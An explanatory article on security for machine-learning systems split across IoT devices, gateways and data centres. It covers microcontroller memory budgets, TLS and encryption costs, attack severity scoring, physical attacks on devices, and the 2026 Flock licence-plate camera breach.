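# Securing machine learning across data centres, networks and Internet of Things devices

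## How machine learning is divided between devices, networks and data centres

Machine learning software derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. An Internet of Things (IoT) device is a physical product with sensors or actuators and a network connection, such as a camera, an electricity meter or a vibration sensor on a factory pump. Many of these devices now use machine learning, which rarely runs in one place. A small model may run on the device and more software on a nearby computer, while a data centre trains models, stores data and manages the fleet (all the devices that one manufacturer or operator looks after). Securing such a system means protecting each of these places, and the links between them, from people who want to steal from it, spy through it or make it behave incorrectly.

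*A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical layout as three tiers: sensing, processing near the device, and management in the cloud. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists faster responses, less network traffic and better privacy among the benefits of running a model where the data is generated. The drawbacks are a smaller, simpler model and more maintenance.

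### One image through the system

A camera that detects people at the entrance to a block of flats might contain a microcontroller, a single-chip computer with kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory and often no full operating system. A gateway in the hallway would connect the camera and other nearby devices to the wider network, and the manufacturer would run a cloud service. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) calls person detection the canonical vision task for TinyML, which is machine learning on microcontroller-class hardware. A small detector can run all day on very little power and switch on a better sensor or a larger model only when somebody appears.

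The path starts at the image sensor. Software on the microcontroller shrinks each picture to the size the model expects, which is 96 by 96 pixels for the reference detector in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, an industry test suite (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021). An attacker may be able to cause a wrong output without logging in or connecting to the device, by showing the lens a suitably printed pattern. An input altered to make a model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. Somebody who opens the case can also feed false pictures into the wires between the sensor and the chip, or copy the real ones.

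The shrunken picture then goes into the model. A model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Running that procedure on a new input is called inference. The chip multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results, passes them through further layers of the same kind and ends with two scores, one for "person" and one for "no person". The reference detector takes up 325 KB and classifies about 86% of its test images correctly. A similar small network in *Wake Vision* reached 85.7% on a different test set, so both get roughly one image in seven wrong even without an attack.

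Those errors are more common when people are farther from the camera. In *Wake Vision*, Banbury and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which combines missed people and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0.91 for people close to the camera and 0.59 for people who filled less than a tenth of the image. An intruder may therefore avoid detection by such a camera by keeping a distance.

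During inference, an attacker may also want to steal the model, because it cost money to develop and a copy makes other attacks easier to prepare. Attackers may also try to control the device through its firmware, the stored software that runs it from start-up. Both attacks usually require physical access, for example to a debugging connector that the manufacturer left open.

When "person" gets the highest score, the camera sends an alert to the gateway. An attacker on the same network could read the alerts to learn when residents come and go, alter or drop them, or flood the gateway until the service stops. The attacker might be a neighbour within radio range or someone who has already broken into another device in the building. The gateway is a more valuable target than any single camera because it handles the traffic of every device behind it.

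A gateway may run the main model as well. Apple's *HomeKit camera security* describes a camera that only detects motion and sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub. The hub decrypts the video, analyses the frames and, if it finds a significant event, encrypts the clip with a random key and uploads it. Because Apple cannot view the clips, an intruder in its data centre would find only encrypted files, but Apple also cannot use them to retrain a model there.

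The manufacturer of the example camera instead stores some of the pictures in readable form, pays people to label them and retrains the detector on the result. An attacker with a stolen password could copy pictures from many buildings at once over the internet. An insider or a supplier, such as a labelling contractor, could tamper with the training examples so that the next model learns something false or contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Cherappa and colleagues point out that such changes spread to the entire fleet while accuracy on ordinary tests stays at the expected level.

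### The model's way back

The retrained model has to be made smaller before it can return to the camera. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, usually eight, by rounding each weight to one of a small set of evenly spaced values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the spacing is 1/127, a weight of 0.3 is stored as the whole number 38, which the chip reads back as 38/127, or about 0.299. A model with 300,000 weights then takes about 300 KB instead of 1.2 MB. In *TinyML Security*, a survey of attacks and defences for microcontroller-class hardware, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat full 8-bit quantisation as a necessity on such hardware because it makes models up to four times smaller and at least three times faster. Quantisation also affects security because the file on the camera differs from the file the engineers trained, so Cherappa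 and colleagues want resistance to attack tested at the precision that the product uses.

The camera must also establish where the file came from. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. On its own, a hash can detect accidental damage, but it does not stop an attacker who can replace both the file and its hash.

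A digital signature closes that gap. The manufacturer hashes the new model and combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave its control, to produce the signature. The camera holds the matching public key, with which it can check signatures but not create them. It hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the result against the signature.

Secure boot applies the same check each time the device starts. The manufacturer typically burns a public key into the hardware, and the chip uses it to verify the firmware before running it, as Huckelberry and colleagues explain. They find that secure boot is readily available on ordinary microcontrollers and adds little overhead. The organisational work is harder. It includes supplying keys securely across many kinds of hardware, as Sen and Dasgupta (2026) mention in *Trustworthy Edge AI*. Secure boot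 covers the model only if the model is part of the signed firmware or the firmware checks it separately.

A valid signature proves who released a model file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is good. If somebody has corrupted the training data, the manufacturer will unknowingly sign a bad model and every camera will accept it. The cameras will also accept a bad model from an attacker who controls both the signing key and the update server, the computer from which the fleet fetches new firmware and models.

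### Goals and access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on models like this one by whether the attacker wants to stop the service, force wrong outputs, or obtain restricted information, which includes the model as well as the data behind it. The taxonomy does not cover taking control of the device, which falls under conventional cybersecurity. For a camera, that goal has to be included, because anyone who controls the firmware can usually achieve the other three.

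One taxonomy classifies attackers by what they can manipulate or use: training data, labels, the model, source code, inputs at run time, or the ability to send queries. In a product spread over three tiers, these capabilities depend largely on which parts the attacker can reach. A passer-by can control the camera's inputs. Someone with the camera on a workbench may control the model, but only on that unit. An internet customer of an online detection service can send queries. Only a supplier, an insider or someone who has broken into the data centre can generally control labels, training data or source code.

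### Hardware classes

The tiers also differ in what protection they can afford. Huckelberry and colleagues give these figures for typical hardware:

| Hardware | Kind | Memory | Storage | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | single-board computer | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | phone | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | microcontroller board | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
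| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | microcontroller board | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | microcontroller board | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

In the example, the gateway could be a Raspberry Pi and the camera a NUCLEO board, which runs the reference person detector. The Pi has 11 times the clock speed of the DISCO board and about 24,000 times the memory. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the general gap as two to three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures the gap in memory is more than four. A defence that works on a phone or a Raspberry Pi may therefore not fit on the camera, even before considering the energy it would use.

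### How severe the attacks are

Huckelberry and colleagues also scored eleven attacks on microcontroller-class devices with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale that runs to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium and scores from 7.0 as high.

| Attack | Access assumed | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a model update | same network | high | 7.5 |
| Intercepting and changing messages | same network | high | 7.5 |
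| Eavesdropping on messages | same network | low | 6.5 |
| Overwriting the device's memory | physical | low | 6.1 |
| Disturbing the chip so that it makes errors (fault injection) | physical | high | 5.7 |
| Reading out the device's memory | physical | low | 4.6 |
| Inferring the model from power use or radio emissions (a side channel) | physical | high | 4.2 |
| Adversarial example | physical | high | 4.2 |
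| Imitating the model by querying it (model extraction) | physical | high | 4.2 |
| Backdoor | physical | high | 4.2 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model (model inversion) | physical | high | 4.2 |

Version 3.1 of the CVSS formula reproduces ten of these scores from the inputs that Huckelberry and colleagues list. The exception is interception, for which the inputs give 6.8, a medium score. The altered update is therefore the only attack whose top score the formula confirms, and that score applies to a weak system that checks updates for transmission errors but cannot tell who sent them.

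The low scores for physical attacks follow from the arithmetic. A CVSS score adds a part for damage, worth at most about 5.9, to a part for ease of attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) sets out the formula for the second part:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the kind of access, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to cooperate. V is only 0.20 for physical access, so E can reach at most 0.91, compared with 2.84 for an attacker on the same network and 3.89 for one on the internet. A physical attack therefore cannot score above 6.8 if the damage stays within the attacked component, as Huckelberry and colleagues assume throughout. Overwriting the camera's memory through physical access scores 6.1, while the same damage would score 8.1 if it could be done just as easily from the same network.

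The reason, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, is that more people can reach a device over a network than can physically touch it. That is sensible for a sensor in a locked plant room, but much less convincing for a camera over a street door, which anyone can reach at night with a ladder. An attacker can also buy an identical camera and take it apart at leisure, and a machine learning model or shared key recovered from it may work across the whole fleet. One of the example rating methods in the car industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has a similar weakness. It rates an attack that needs physical access as very unlikely to succeed, whatever the asset and whoever the attacker, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes.

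Some of this is misuse of the scale. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, says the score measures severity, not risk. It provides separate "environmental" metrics that operators can use to adjust the score to their own circumstances, and the operator of a few thousand street-door cameras has good reason to use them.

The table also covers only one of the three tiers. Huckelberry and colleagues deliberately left out the network infrastructure behind the device, and none of their eleven attacks comes in over the internet. CVSS has no access category for suppliers. Huckelberry and colleagues scored the backdoor as a physical attack, although they say the attacker needs the training data and the training process, which for the example camera are both in the data centre.

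## What security costs on small devices

The example camera has to run its protections in whatever memory the person detector leaves free. A microcontroller has two kinds of memory. Storage, usually flash, keeps the firmware and the model's weights when the power is off. RAM holds what the chip is working on, such as a picture, the detector's intermediate results and the keys of an open connection. Phones add a large separate memory outside the processor chip, but microcontrollers typically have only what is on the chip, as Banbury, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *MicroNets*.

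A program that runs out of RAM may stop or, worse, overwrite its own data. *MicroFlow* (2024) reports that this can happen on the widely used Cortex-M processors when the stack, where a program keeps temporary values, grows too large. A protection that barely fits in RAM can therefore make a device less safe.

### A worked memory budget

The budget below puts the camera's software on the DISCO-F746NG, the smallest board in the earlier hardware table. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020), which describes the most widely used inference software for microcontrollers, reports 82 KB of working memory (RAM) for a model closely related to the reference person detector. *MicroNets* reports another 4 KB of RAM and 37 KB of storage for the interpreter, the part of that software that steps through the model. Huckelberry and colleagues cite "tens of KBs" of RAM and 40 KB of storage for the network stack, the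 software that handles internet traffic.

| Item | RAM (KB) | Storage (KB) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 340 | 1,024 | specification |
| Detector weights | – | 325 | measured |
| Detector working memory | 82 | – | measured on a similar model |
| Interpreter | 4 | 37 | measured |
| One grey picture, 320 × 240 pixels | 77 | – | calculated, picture size assumed |
| Operating system | 10 | 30 | assumed |
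| Network stack | 40 | 40 | storage documented, RAM assumed |
| Application and drivers | 20 | 100 | assumed |
| **Left for security** | **107** | **492** | |

*MicroNets* lists only 320 KB of RAM for this chip, which would cut the remainder to 87 KB. The picture also needs memory. *Openmv* (2017) describes a camera that has a similar processor and 512 KB of RAM, and uses its main memory block for pictures and other image data. A colour picture at two bytes per pixel would take 154 KB on the smaller board and leave 30 KB for security.

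The choice of model matters even more. Everything else in the budget takes 151 KB of RAM, so the detector can use at most 189 KB. *Pex* (2022) compares several detectors, including one that is 88.5% accurate, with a peak memory use of 200 KB and a size of 616 KB, and another that is 86.7% accurate, with a peak memory use of 28 KB and a size of 128 KB. The more accurate one does not fit even on an unprotected camera. The other is 1.8 percentage points less accurate but uses 172 KB less RAM, a saving several times what an encrypted connection needs.

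Model designers often have an incentive to use as much of a device's memory as they can. *MicroNets*, by Banbury and colleagues, criticises earlier models for not fully using the available memory, although it warns that application code and an operating system also need room. The larger model in *MiLSD* (2026), which detects straight lines in images, was deliberately sized to nearly fill a chip's 1 MB of RAM. Sizing a model this way leaves almost no memory for security measures added later.

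### Encrypted connections

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects most web traffic. Datagram TLS (DTLS) is a variant for connections that may lose messages or deliver them out of order. Both begin with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret key and at least one proves its identity. They can do this with certificates, which are signed statements linking a public key to its owner, or with a pre-shared key installed on both sides beforehand. After the handshake, they protect the messages themselves with encryption that needs much less computation.

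Restuccia, Tschofenig and Baccelli (2020), in *Low-Power IoT Communication Security*, measured the costs on Cortex-M microcontrollers. They did all the cryptography in software, although their main board had an accelerator for it. These are their results for TLS 1.3, the current version, with the library Mbed TLS:

| Cost | Pre-shared key | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 24 KB | 53 KB |
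| RAM, heap and stack together | 16 KB | 22 KB |
| Data exchanged in the handshake | about 0.4 KB | about 1.4 KB |
| Battery charge per handshake | 2.3 millicoulombs | 63.4 millicoulombs |

On the budgeted board, TLS with certificates would leave 85 KB of RAM and 439 KB of storage. Settings can considerably change how much memory TLS uses. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) cites figures from the chipmaker Espressif showing that Mbed TLS on its ESP32 microcontroller uses 42 KB of heap by default and 22 KB when the library allocates its buffers only as needed. Either amount would fit on the budgeted board.

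The energy used for security depends mostly on how often the camera connects. A 1,000 milliampere-hour battery, which holds 3,600 coulombs, would last 39 days if it powered only a certificate handshake every minute, and about 155 years if it powered only one a day. Keeping a connection open, or resuming an old one, therefore saves far more energy than trimming the protocol.

Pre-shared keys use even fewer resources, but they can expose past traffic if somebody steals a device, such as a camera on a wall, and extracts its key. With certificates, TLS 1.3 always creates a fresh secret for each connection, so an attacker who later steals the camera's long-term key cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. This step is optional with a pre-shared key, and the configuration that uses the fewest resources omits it.

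Processor time varies more than memory does. Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026), in *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, timed 1,000 handshakes for each of 36 combinations of algorithms. They used three microcontroller boards and a Raspberry Pi Zero, a single-board computer running Linux. The table gives median times in milliseconds for three ways of agreeing on a key, each combined with a conventional RSA signature. P-256 and X25519 are elliptic-curve methods in common use. ML-KEM-512 is a newer, post-quantum method, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

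| Board | Clock speed | RAM | P-256 | X25519 | ML-KEM-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pico W | 125 MHz | 264 KB | 738 | 334 | 194 |
| Pico 2 W | 150 MHz | 520 KB | 79 | 65 | 62 |
| ESP32 | 240 MHz | 328 KB | 122 | 874 | 98 |
| Raspberry Pi Zero | 1 GHz | 512 MB | 22 | 18 | 17 |

The ESP32 shows how much difference hardware support can make. It has circuits for the large-number arithmetic behind P-256 and RSA but none for X25519, and the library that Gillot and colleagues used has no X25519 code optimised for this processor. X25519 therefore runs in generic software, and the handshake takes seven times as long.

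### Does TLS fit on a microcontroller?

Huckelberry and colleagues state in the introduction to *TinyML Security* that TLS "cannot be implemented" on TinyML devices, but later say only that it may be difficult, if possible at all. They base this on library sizes and call for measurements, although Restuccia and colleagues had published some measurements four years earlier.

Those measurements contradict the stronger statement even in Huckelberry and colleagues' own example. In it, a speech model on a chip with 320 KB of RAM and 1 MB of storage leaves 102 KB of RAM and 312 KB of storage free. The network stack and TLS with certificates would together need roughly 62 KB of that RAM and 93 KB of that storage.

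Their position is also inconsistent. They consider the encryption and key-agreement algorithms in TLS feasible on these devices, and they call a 55 KB package of network stack, update protocol and cryptographic libraries a viable way to secure updates. TLS consists largely of the same components. Restuccia and colleagues found that cryptography accounts for more than 70% of the storage TLS needs when it uses certificates.

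Whether the claim holds depends on the class of device:

- **8-bit chips with a few kilobytes of RAM.** The claim is right. The ATmega328 has 2 KB of RAM, and a toy model that approximates a sine curve already took 1.7 KB of it in *MicroFlow*. The smallest TLS configuration that Restuccia and colleagues measured needs 3.5 KB.
- **Chips with around 128 KB of RAM.** Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022), in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*, call this typical. A model that listens for a spoken keyword needs about 13 KB in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, so under the assumptions of the budget about 40 KB would remain, enough for TLS. The reference person detector would not fit beside it.
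- **Chips with 256 KB or more.** The claim is wrong. The Pico W has a Cortex-M0+, a processor that Huckelberry and colleagues themselves count as TinyML class, and it completes conventional handshakes in under 0.8 seconds.

Some doubt remains because neither experiment ran a machine learning model at the same time, and Gillot and colleagues switched off the check that a trusted authority had issued the server's certificate. However, the model and the handshake can take turns, because the inference software in *MicroFlow* releases its working memory after each picture, and a handshake could then use it.

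Huckelberry and colleagues make a better argument about radio links. Many small devices have no direct internet connection and use Bluetooth Low Energy, Zigbee or LoRaWAN (a slow, long-range radio system), each with its own security features. A handshake of more than a kilobyte is a serious burden on a very slow link, even if the chip has plenty of memory.

### Encrypting what the device stores

The standard cipher AES is small and fast. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an implementation that has less than 1 KB of code and encrypts data in microseconds. Encrypting a stored password or a few saved alerts therefore takes very little time or memory.

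Keeping the model encrypted is harder because the chip needs all the weights for every picture. A decrypted copy would take 325 KB of RAM, but only 107 KB is available, so the camera would have to decrypt the weights piece by piece during each inference. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and the model fills about 20,000 of them. At an assumed 10 microseconds per block in software, decryption would add 0.2 seconds to every picture. That would be tolerable for a camera that checks the doorway every few seconds, but not for one that analyses video. Huckelberry and colleagues consider constant encryption and decryption of memory too demanding for this class of device, but they give no measurement. A chip with an AES circuit, such as the ESP32, could decrypt the weights faster.

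### Masking against power analysis

A chip running encryption can leak the key through its power use. Gillot and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used 4,000 power recordings to break a signature algorithm in the same library. Masking counters this by combining each secret value with a fresh random number, so the power use at any one moment no longer depends on the secret alone.

Masking is difficult because AES uses a lookup table to replace each byte with another. A masked byte would select the wrong entry, so the chip needs a different table for each mask. It can compute a new table each time, which takes time, or keep all of them ready. With 256 possible masks and 256 one-byte entries per table, the full set occupies 64 KB. This is consistent with Huckelberry and colleagues, who report a choice between doubling the computation time and using more than 64 KB of memory. In the budgeted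 camera, the full set would take up most of the RAM left after TLS, though it might fit in storage.

In the worst case cited, masking multiplied the computation by more than seven and the RAM by eleven. Masking the detector at that rate would increase its working memory from 82 KB to about 900 KB. But even a sevenfold slowdown hardly matters for a single key that the camera uses once a day. Masking keys is therefore practical on devices that are far too small to mask a model.

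### Adversarial training

Some defences require no extra memory or computation on the device. In adversarial training, engineers train the model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Each training step takes several times as much computation because the training program must first search for a damaging alteration, but this happens in the data centre. The finished model has the same number of weights and performs the same operations as one trained normally. Huckelberry and colleagues therefore consider training-based defences the most realistic kind for TinyML, ahead of those that clean up each input on the device.

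If engineers choose a larger network to make up for the accuracy lost to robustness, the device needs more time and energy for each picture. In *MicroNets*, Banbury and colleagues measured randomly generated models and found that running time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of operations, while power stayed nearly constant. So a robust model with twice the operations would use about twice the time and energy per picture.

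### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The camera could send pictures to a large cloud model whose operator cannot view them. *Zeppelin* (2026) compares the time that different processors need to encrypt one batch of numbers:

| Processor | Kind | Assistance | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | microcontroller | software only | 737 ms |
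| Cortex-A7, 494 MHz | larger application processor | software only | 77 ms |
| Cortex-M55, 800 MHz | microcontroller | vector instructions | 8.81 ms |

The M4 and A7 results are for batches of 2,048 numbers, so a 96 by 96 picture would need five batches, which would take 3.7 seconds on the M4. The M55 handles 4,096 numbers in a batch and would need about 26 milliseconds for the same picture. The M55 also used a different encryption scheme, so the comparison is not controlled. Its higher clock speed explains a factor of 12.5 in the 84-fold difference in time per batch between the two microcontrollers. The remaining factor of 6.7 comes from the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and the other differences combined.

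Encryption is thus becoming practical on the newest microcontrollers. The rest of the method still requires a lot of computation, because the server has to run the entire model on encrypted numbers. Saha and colleagues list heavy network traffic as another drawback. The camera also can't give a fast local answer, which was one reason to put a model on it.

### Limits outside the memory budget

A server keeps logs that help its operator reconstruct an attack, but a microcontroller has little room for them. *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022) warns that its flash also wears out with repeated writing. If the camera writes one 64-byte entry a minute into a 4 KB block that survives 10,000 erasures, an assumed but ordinary figure, the block fills up 22 times a day and wears out in about 15 months. Spreading the entries over more blocks or sending them to the gateway reduces the wear, but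 the first uses more storage and the second uses radio energy. Gillot and colleagues had to capture their microcontrollers' results from a screen because the boards could not save files. They also could not report how much RAM was free when a handshake failed.

Battery-powered devices also sleep most of the time. An operator cannot query a sleeping camera about a suspected break-in or immediately withdraw a stolen key from it. Sleep also interferes with encrypted connections, because routers drop idle connections and the device may wake with a different network address. Restuccia and colleagues recommend using DTLS to attach an identifier to each message, so that the server can recognise the device without a new handshake. Devices that run on harvested energy instead of batteries have a harder problem. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and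 colleagues, 2026) describes how their unreliable power supply forces them to save their progress repeatedly. A power cut during a handshake would normally mean starting it again.

Fleets often mix hardware, since manufacturers change chips when prices or supplies change. In the handshake table, X25519 is more than twice as fast as P-256 on the Pico W but seven times slower on the ESP32. A manufacturer with both chips in its cameras has to maintain two configurations or accept poor performance on one chip. ML-KEM-512 is the fastest of the three on every board, but a server that older cameras also use would still have to support the conventional methods.

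The last limit is time, because a camera may stay on a wall for ten years or more, possibly longer than the chipmaker or library developers maintain their software. Security software also grows. Moving from TLS 1.2 to 1.3 took about 6 KB of extra storage in the certificate configuration measured above, which would not have fit on a camera with full storage. The change to post-quantum cryptography is larger. According to Gillot and colleagues, Britain, the European Union and the United States have set deadlines between 2028 and 2035 for critical systems. The Pico W can run the smallest post-quantum key exchange and signature together in 197 milliseconds, but it ran out of memory in 15 of the 36 combinations, including every one with either of the two larger post-quantum signatures. If a regulator or customer required those signatures, a firmware update could not add the missing RAM.

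## When the attacker holds the device

Whoever steals the example camera, or buys an identical one, can connect to its circuit board, measure the chip while it runs and keep trying after mistakes. Huckelberry and colleagues review the published attacks of this kind on small hardware, for which the equipment ranges from an SD card reader to a laser:

| Method | Typical equipment | What the attacker obtains |
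|---|---|---|
| Serial console (UART) | serial adapter | often a command line on the device |
| Debug port (JTAG or SWD) | device programmer | a copy of the device's memory |
| Direct reading of an eMMC storage chip | SD card reader | a copy of everything stored |
| Power or electromagnetic analysis | probe and oscilloscope | the model's weights, sometimes its structure |
| Voltage or clock disturbance | small microcontroller or reprogrammable chip | skipped instructions, such as a signature check |
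| Light or electromagnetic pulses | laser or pulse generator | changed bits or skipped instructions |

### Open ports and readable storage

Engineers use debug ports to load firmware and find bugs during development. If the manufacturer leaves them open, an attacker needs little skill to exploit them. Huckelberry and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used open ports or copied storage chips on three Amazon products and on devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus.

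An attacker with a hardware programmer could copy all 2 MB of the example camera's chip storage, including the firmware, the detector's weights and any keys. This copy of the model is exact, unlike an imitation made by querying it, and the attacker can test adversarial examples against it on an ordinary computer.

An attacker can often use an open port to write to the device as well as read from it. The attacker could change some weights to plant a backdoor, replace the whole detector, or alter the code that shrinks each picture before the model receives it. Altering that code leaves the model file unchanged, so a check of the model alone would miss it.

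Removing the connectors from the circuit board does not help much, because an attacker with the right tools can put them back. Locks inside the chip work better. On chips from STMicroelectronics, which makes the example camera's board, the highest level of read-out protection stops the debug port from accessing flash and RAM but still allows the device to install updates. Write protection blocks changes to chosen areas of storage.

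The same company's chips can also mark an area of memory as executable but not readable. That protects the inference code but not an ordinary model, because the inference code has to read the weights as data. Locking a port also shuts out the manufacturer's own engineers when a customer returns a faulty camera, so manufacturers have a reason to leave ports open.

A locked port protects only the memory inside the chip. Larger cameras keep their pictures on a separate storage chip, which an attacker can read directly. Huckelberry and colleagues see only three remaining defences for eMMC chips: encrypting sensitive data, deleting it after use, or choosing storage that is harder to copy.

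### The Flock licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, a US company, supplies police forces and other customers with roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) describes how a group calling itself stegan0gram pulled down a Flock camera from above a roadway and copied nearly all its data. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to a transparency non-profit, which passed them to WIRED. 404 Media and WIRED published a joint analysis on 16 September 2026.

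Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that the camera runs Android and has a processor similar to those in midrange smartphones. A shortage of memory therefore does not explain its weaknesses.

Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras, but it covered only some of the storage partitions, which software treats as separate disks. One unencrypted partition, called "media", held a key that opened another area containing much of the camera's video and still images. According to Cox, much of the most sensitive storage remained encrypted and inaccessible to the hackers.

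TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips are silent and last one to two seconds each, which adds up to roughly 8 to 15 hours of video. Logs covering about 21 days recorded some 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, with about 28 images for a typical vehicle. The camera generated that many images, but the total is not a count of what the hackers recovered. The camera selected and cropped the useful images and uploaded them over a mobile connection, and Flock's servers appear to have read the plates.

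The copied software also showed that the camera detects people and bicycles as well as vehicles and plates. The investigators found people in 11 of the clips, all on motorcycles, and found no evidence of active facial recognition.

Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, examined the published files further. Flock built the software in June 2025, but its Android security fixes stopped at June 2018. Nineteen of Flock's 20 apps on the camera shared a library containing a fixed key. The camera sends this key and its network hardware address to a Flock server, and apparently receives its login details in return. Lee concludes that anyone with the key could "presumably" obtain the login details of any Flock camera. Lee did not test this, and warns that using the leaked credentials without permission is illegal.

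Researchers had found similar mistakes a year earlier. *CVE-2025-59407* (2025), from the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a Flock app that contained a private key in a password-protected file, along with the password. NIST's *CVE-2025-59405 Detail* describes another app with a readable key for an outside service. It says attackers can trivially decompile such apps, turning them back into readable code.

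Attackers could access some Flock cameras without touching them. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reports that at least 60 Condor cameras, which follow people rather than vehicles, were streaming to the open internet. Anyone could watch without a password, download 30 days of video and change the settings. A reporter stood under one in California and watched its live stream on a phone.

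### Flock's reply

In May 2025, Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) acknowledged an enabled debug interface, fixed credentials and readable code on the company's devices, but called the flaws immaterial. It argued that an attacker would need knowledge of debugging and physical access to a camera several feet above normal height, and would still get no footage because pictures stay on the device only briefly. Flock saw no need at that time to fix devices already in use, but promised over-the-air updates and better factory settings. In November, Flock Safety (2025) repeated that attackers needed physical access and "intimate knowledge" of the hardware.

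The statement about footage was wrong for the camera that stegan0gram took. Its logs contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution pictures when the storage was full, which suggests that the camera was not deleting data fast enough to make room for them.

The need for physical access is as weak a barrier for a device on a public pole as for one over a street door. An attacker may not even have to remove a camera to compromise it. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes a sequence of button presses on the back of the camera that switches on a Wi-Fi hotspot, through which an attacker can install software. The person who discovered the flaw said that waiting for the hotspot was the longest part.

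NIST's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail* records a related flaw in which one of the camera's apps accepted administrative commands without a login, so anyone on the same local network could open a command line. An operator is likely to notice a missing camera but could easily overlook a few button presses. The need for specialist knowledge also does not remain a barrier for long, because the hackers say they are publishing their method for others to copy.

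Some of the flaws may not require access to the victim's camera. INCIBE lists a CVSS severity score of 9.8 for the private key in the app, and only an attack that works over the internet can score that high. The score therefore contradicts Flock's description, but INCIBE does not say in the entry what the key opens, and the score may overstate the danger.

Flock Safety also says in a fact sheet that access to one camera gives no access to other cameras or to the company's cloud. Lee's finding casts doubt on this claim, but the doubt remains a suspicion without a test. TechSpot notes that the September investigation did not involve a remote breach of Flock's cloud.

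Flock's Condor cameras could be reached without physical access. According to 404 Media, Flock blamed a troubleshooting interface that was temporarily reachable from the internet, called it an "isolated configuration issue" and compared the video to what anyone can see from a public road. The comparison is poor, because a person at the roadside cannot replay the past 30 days or watch dozens of places at once.

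Flock is right that stealing footage by taking cameras down is slow and risky. Each theft yields recordings from only one location, and police have arrested people for tampering with the cameras. But a thief can reach further if the stolen camera contains a secret that also gives access to other devices or systems. Designers should expect devices on public poles to be stolen and ensure that each theft exposes only the stolen device.

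Flock Safety responded in September 2026 that removing its cameras is illegal, that it had received no report through its disclosure process and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. On 22 September, the company announced in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that it had fixed the critical and high-severity problems that the security firm Bishop Fox found in a test.

### A separate key for each device

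A manufacturer can give every camera its own key without keeping a long list of keys. In the factory, it combines a master key with the camera's serial number by means of a one-way function, F, and writes the result into the chip:

device key = F(master key, serial number)

The server can recompute a camera's key whenever it needs to. Someone who extracts one camera's key cannot use it to calculate the master key or another camera's key. In a fleet of 10,000 cameras, one theft therefore exposes one key, which the operator can block without disturbing the other cameras. The master key becomes the most valuable secret in the system and has to stay in the data centre or factory.

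How a camera first obtains its key matters just as much. In the setup Lee describes, each Flock camera has its own login details, but a shared key and a hardware address appear to be enough to request them. A hardware address is not secret, because a device broadcasts it on every local network it joins.

The chip should also store the key where software can use it but not read it, such as in an area that only the encryption circuit can access. This prevents an attacker from copying the key, but one who controls the firmware can still use the circuit to decrypt whatever is stored.

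An unattended device, such as a camera, has to start by itself after a power cut. It can't keep its storage locked until someone enters a passcode, as a phone can, so everything needed to unlock the storage must be inside the case or come from a server. Secure boot helps if the chip releases the key only to signed firmware, but a flaw in that firmware can still let an attacker use the key. Lee lists two publicly known flaws, with fixes available since 2018 and 2021, that would probably let any program on the copied Flock camera take full control of it.

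### Leaving less to steal

A camera can protect footage that is waiting for upload by encrypting each clip with a fresh random key. It then encrypts that key with the server's public key and erases the unencrypted key. Only the server's private key can unlock the clip, so the keys on the camera would not help a thief. This method does not protect the detector's weights, which the camera needs for every picture, or pictures taken after an attacker has changed the firmware.

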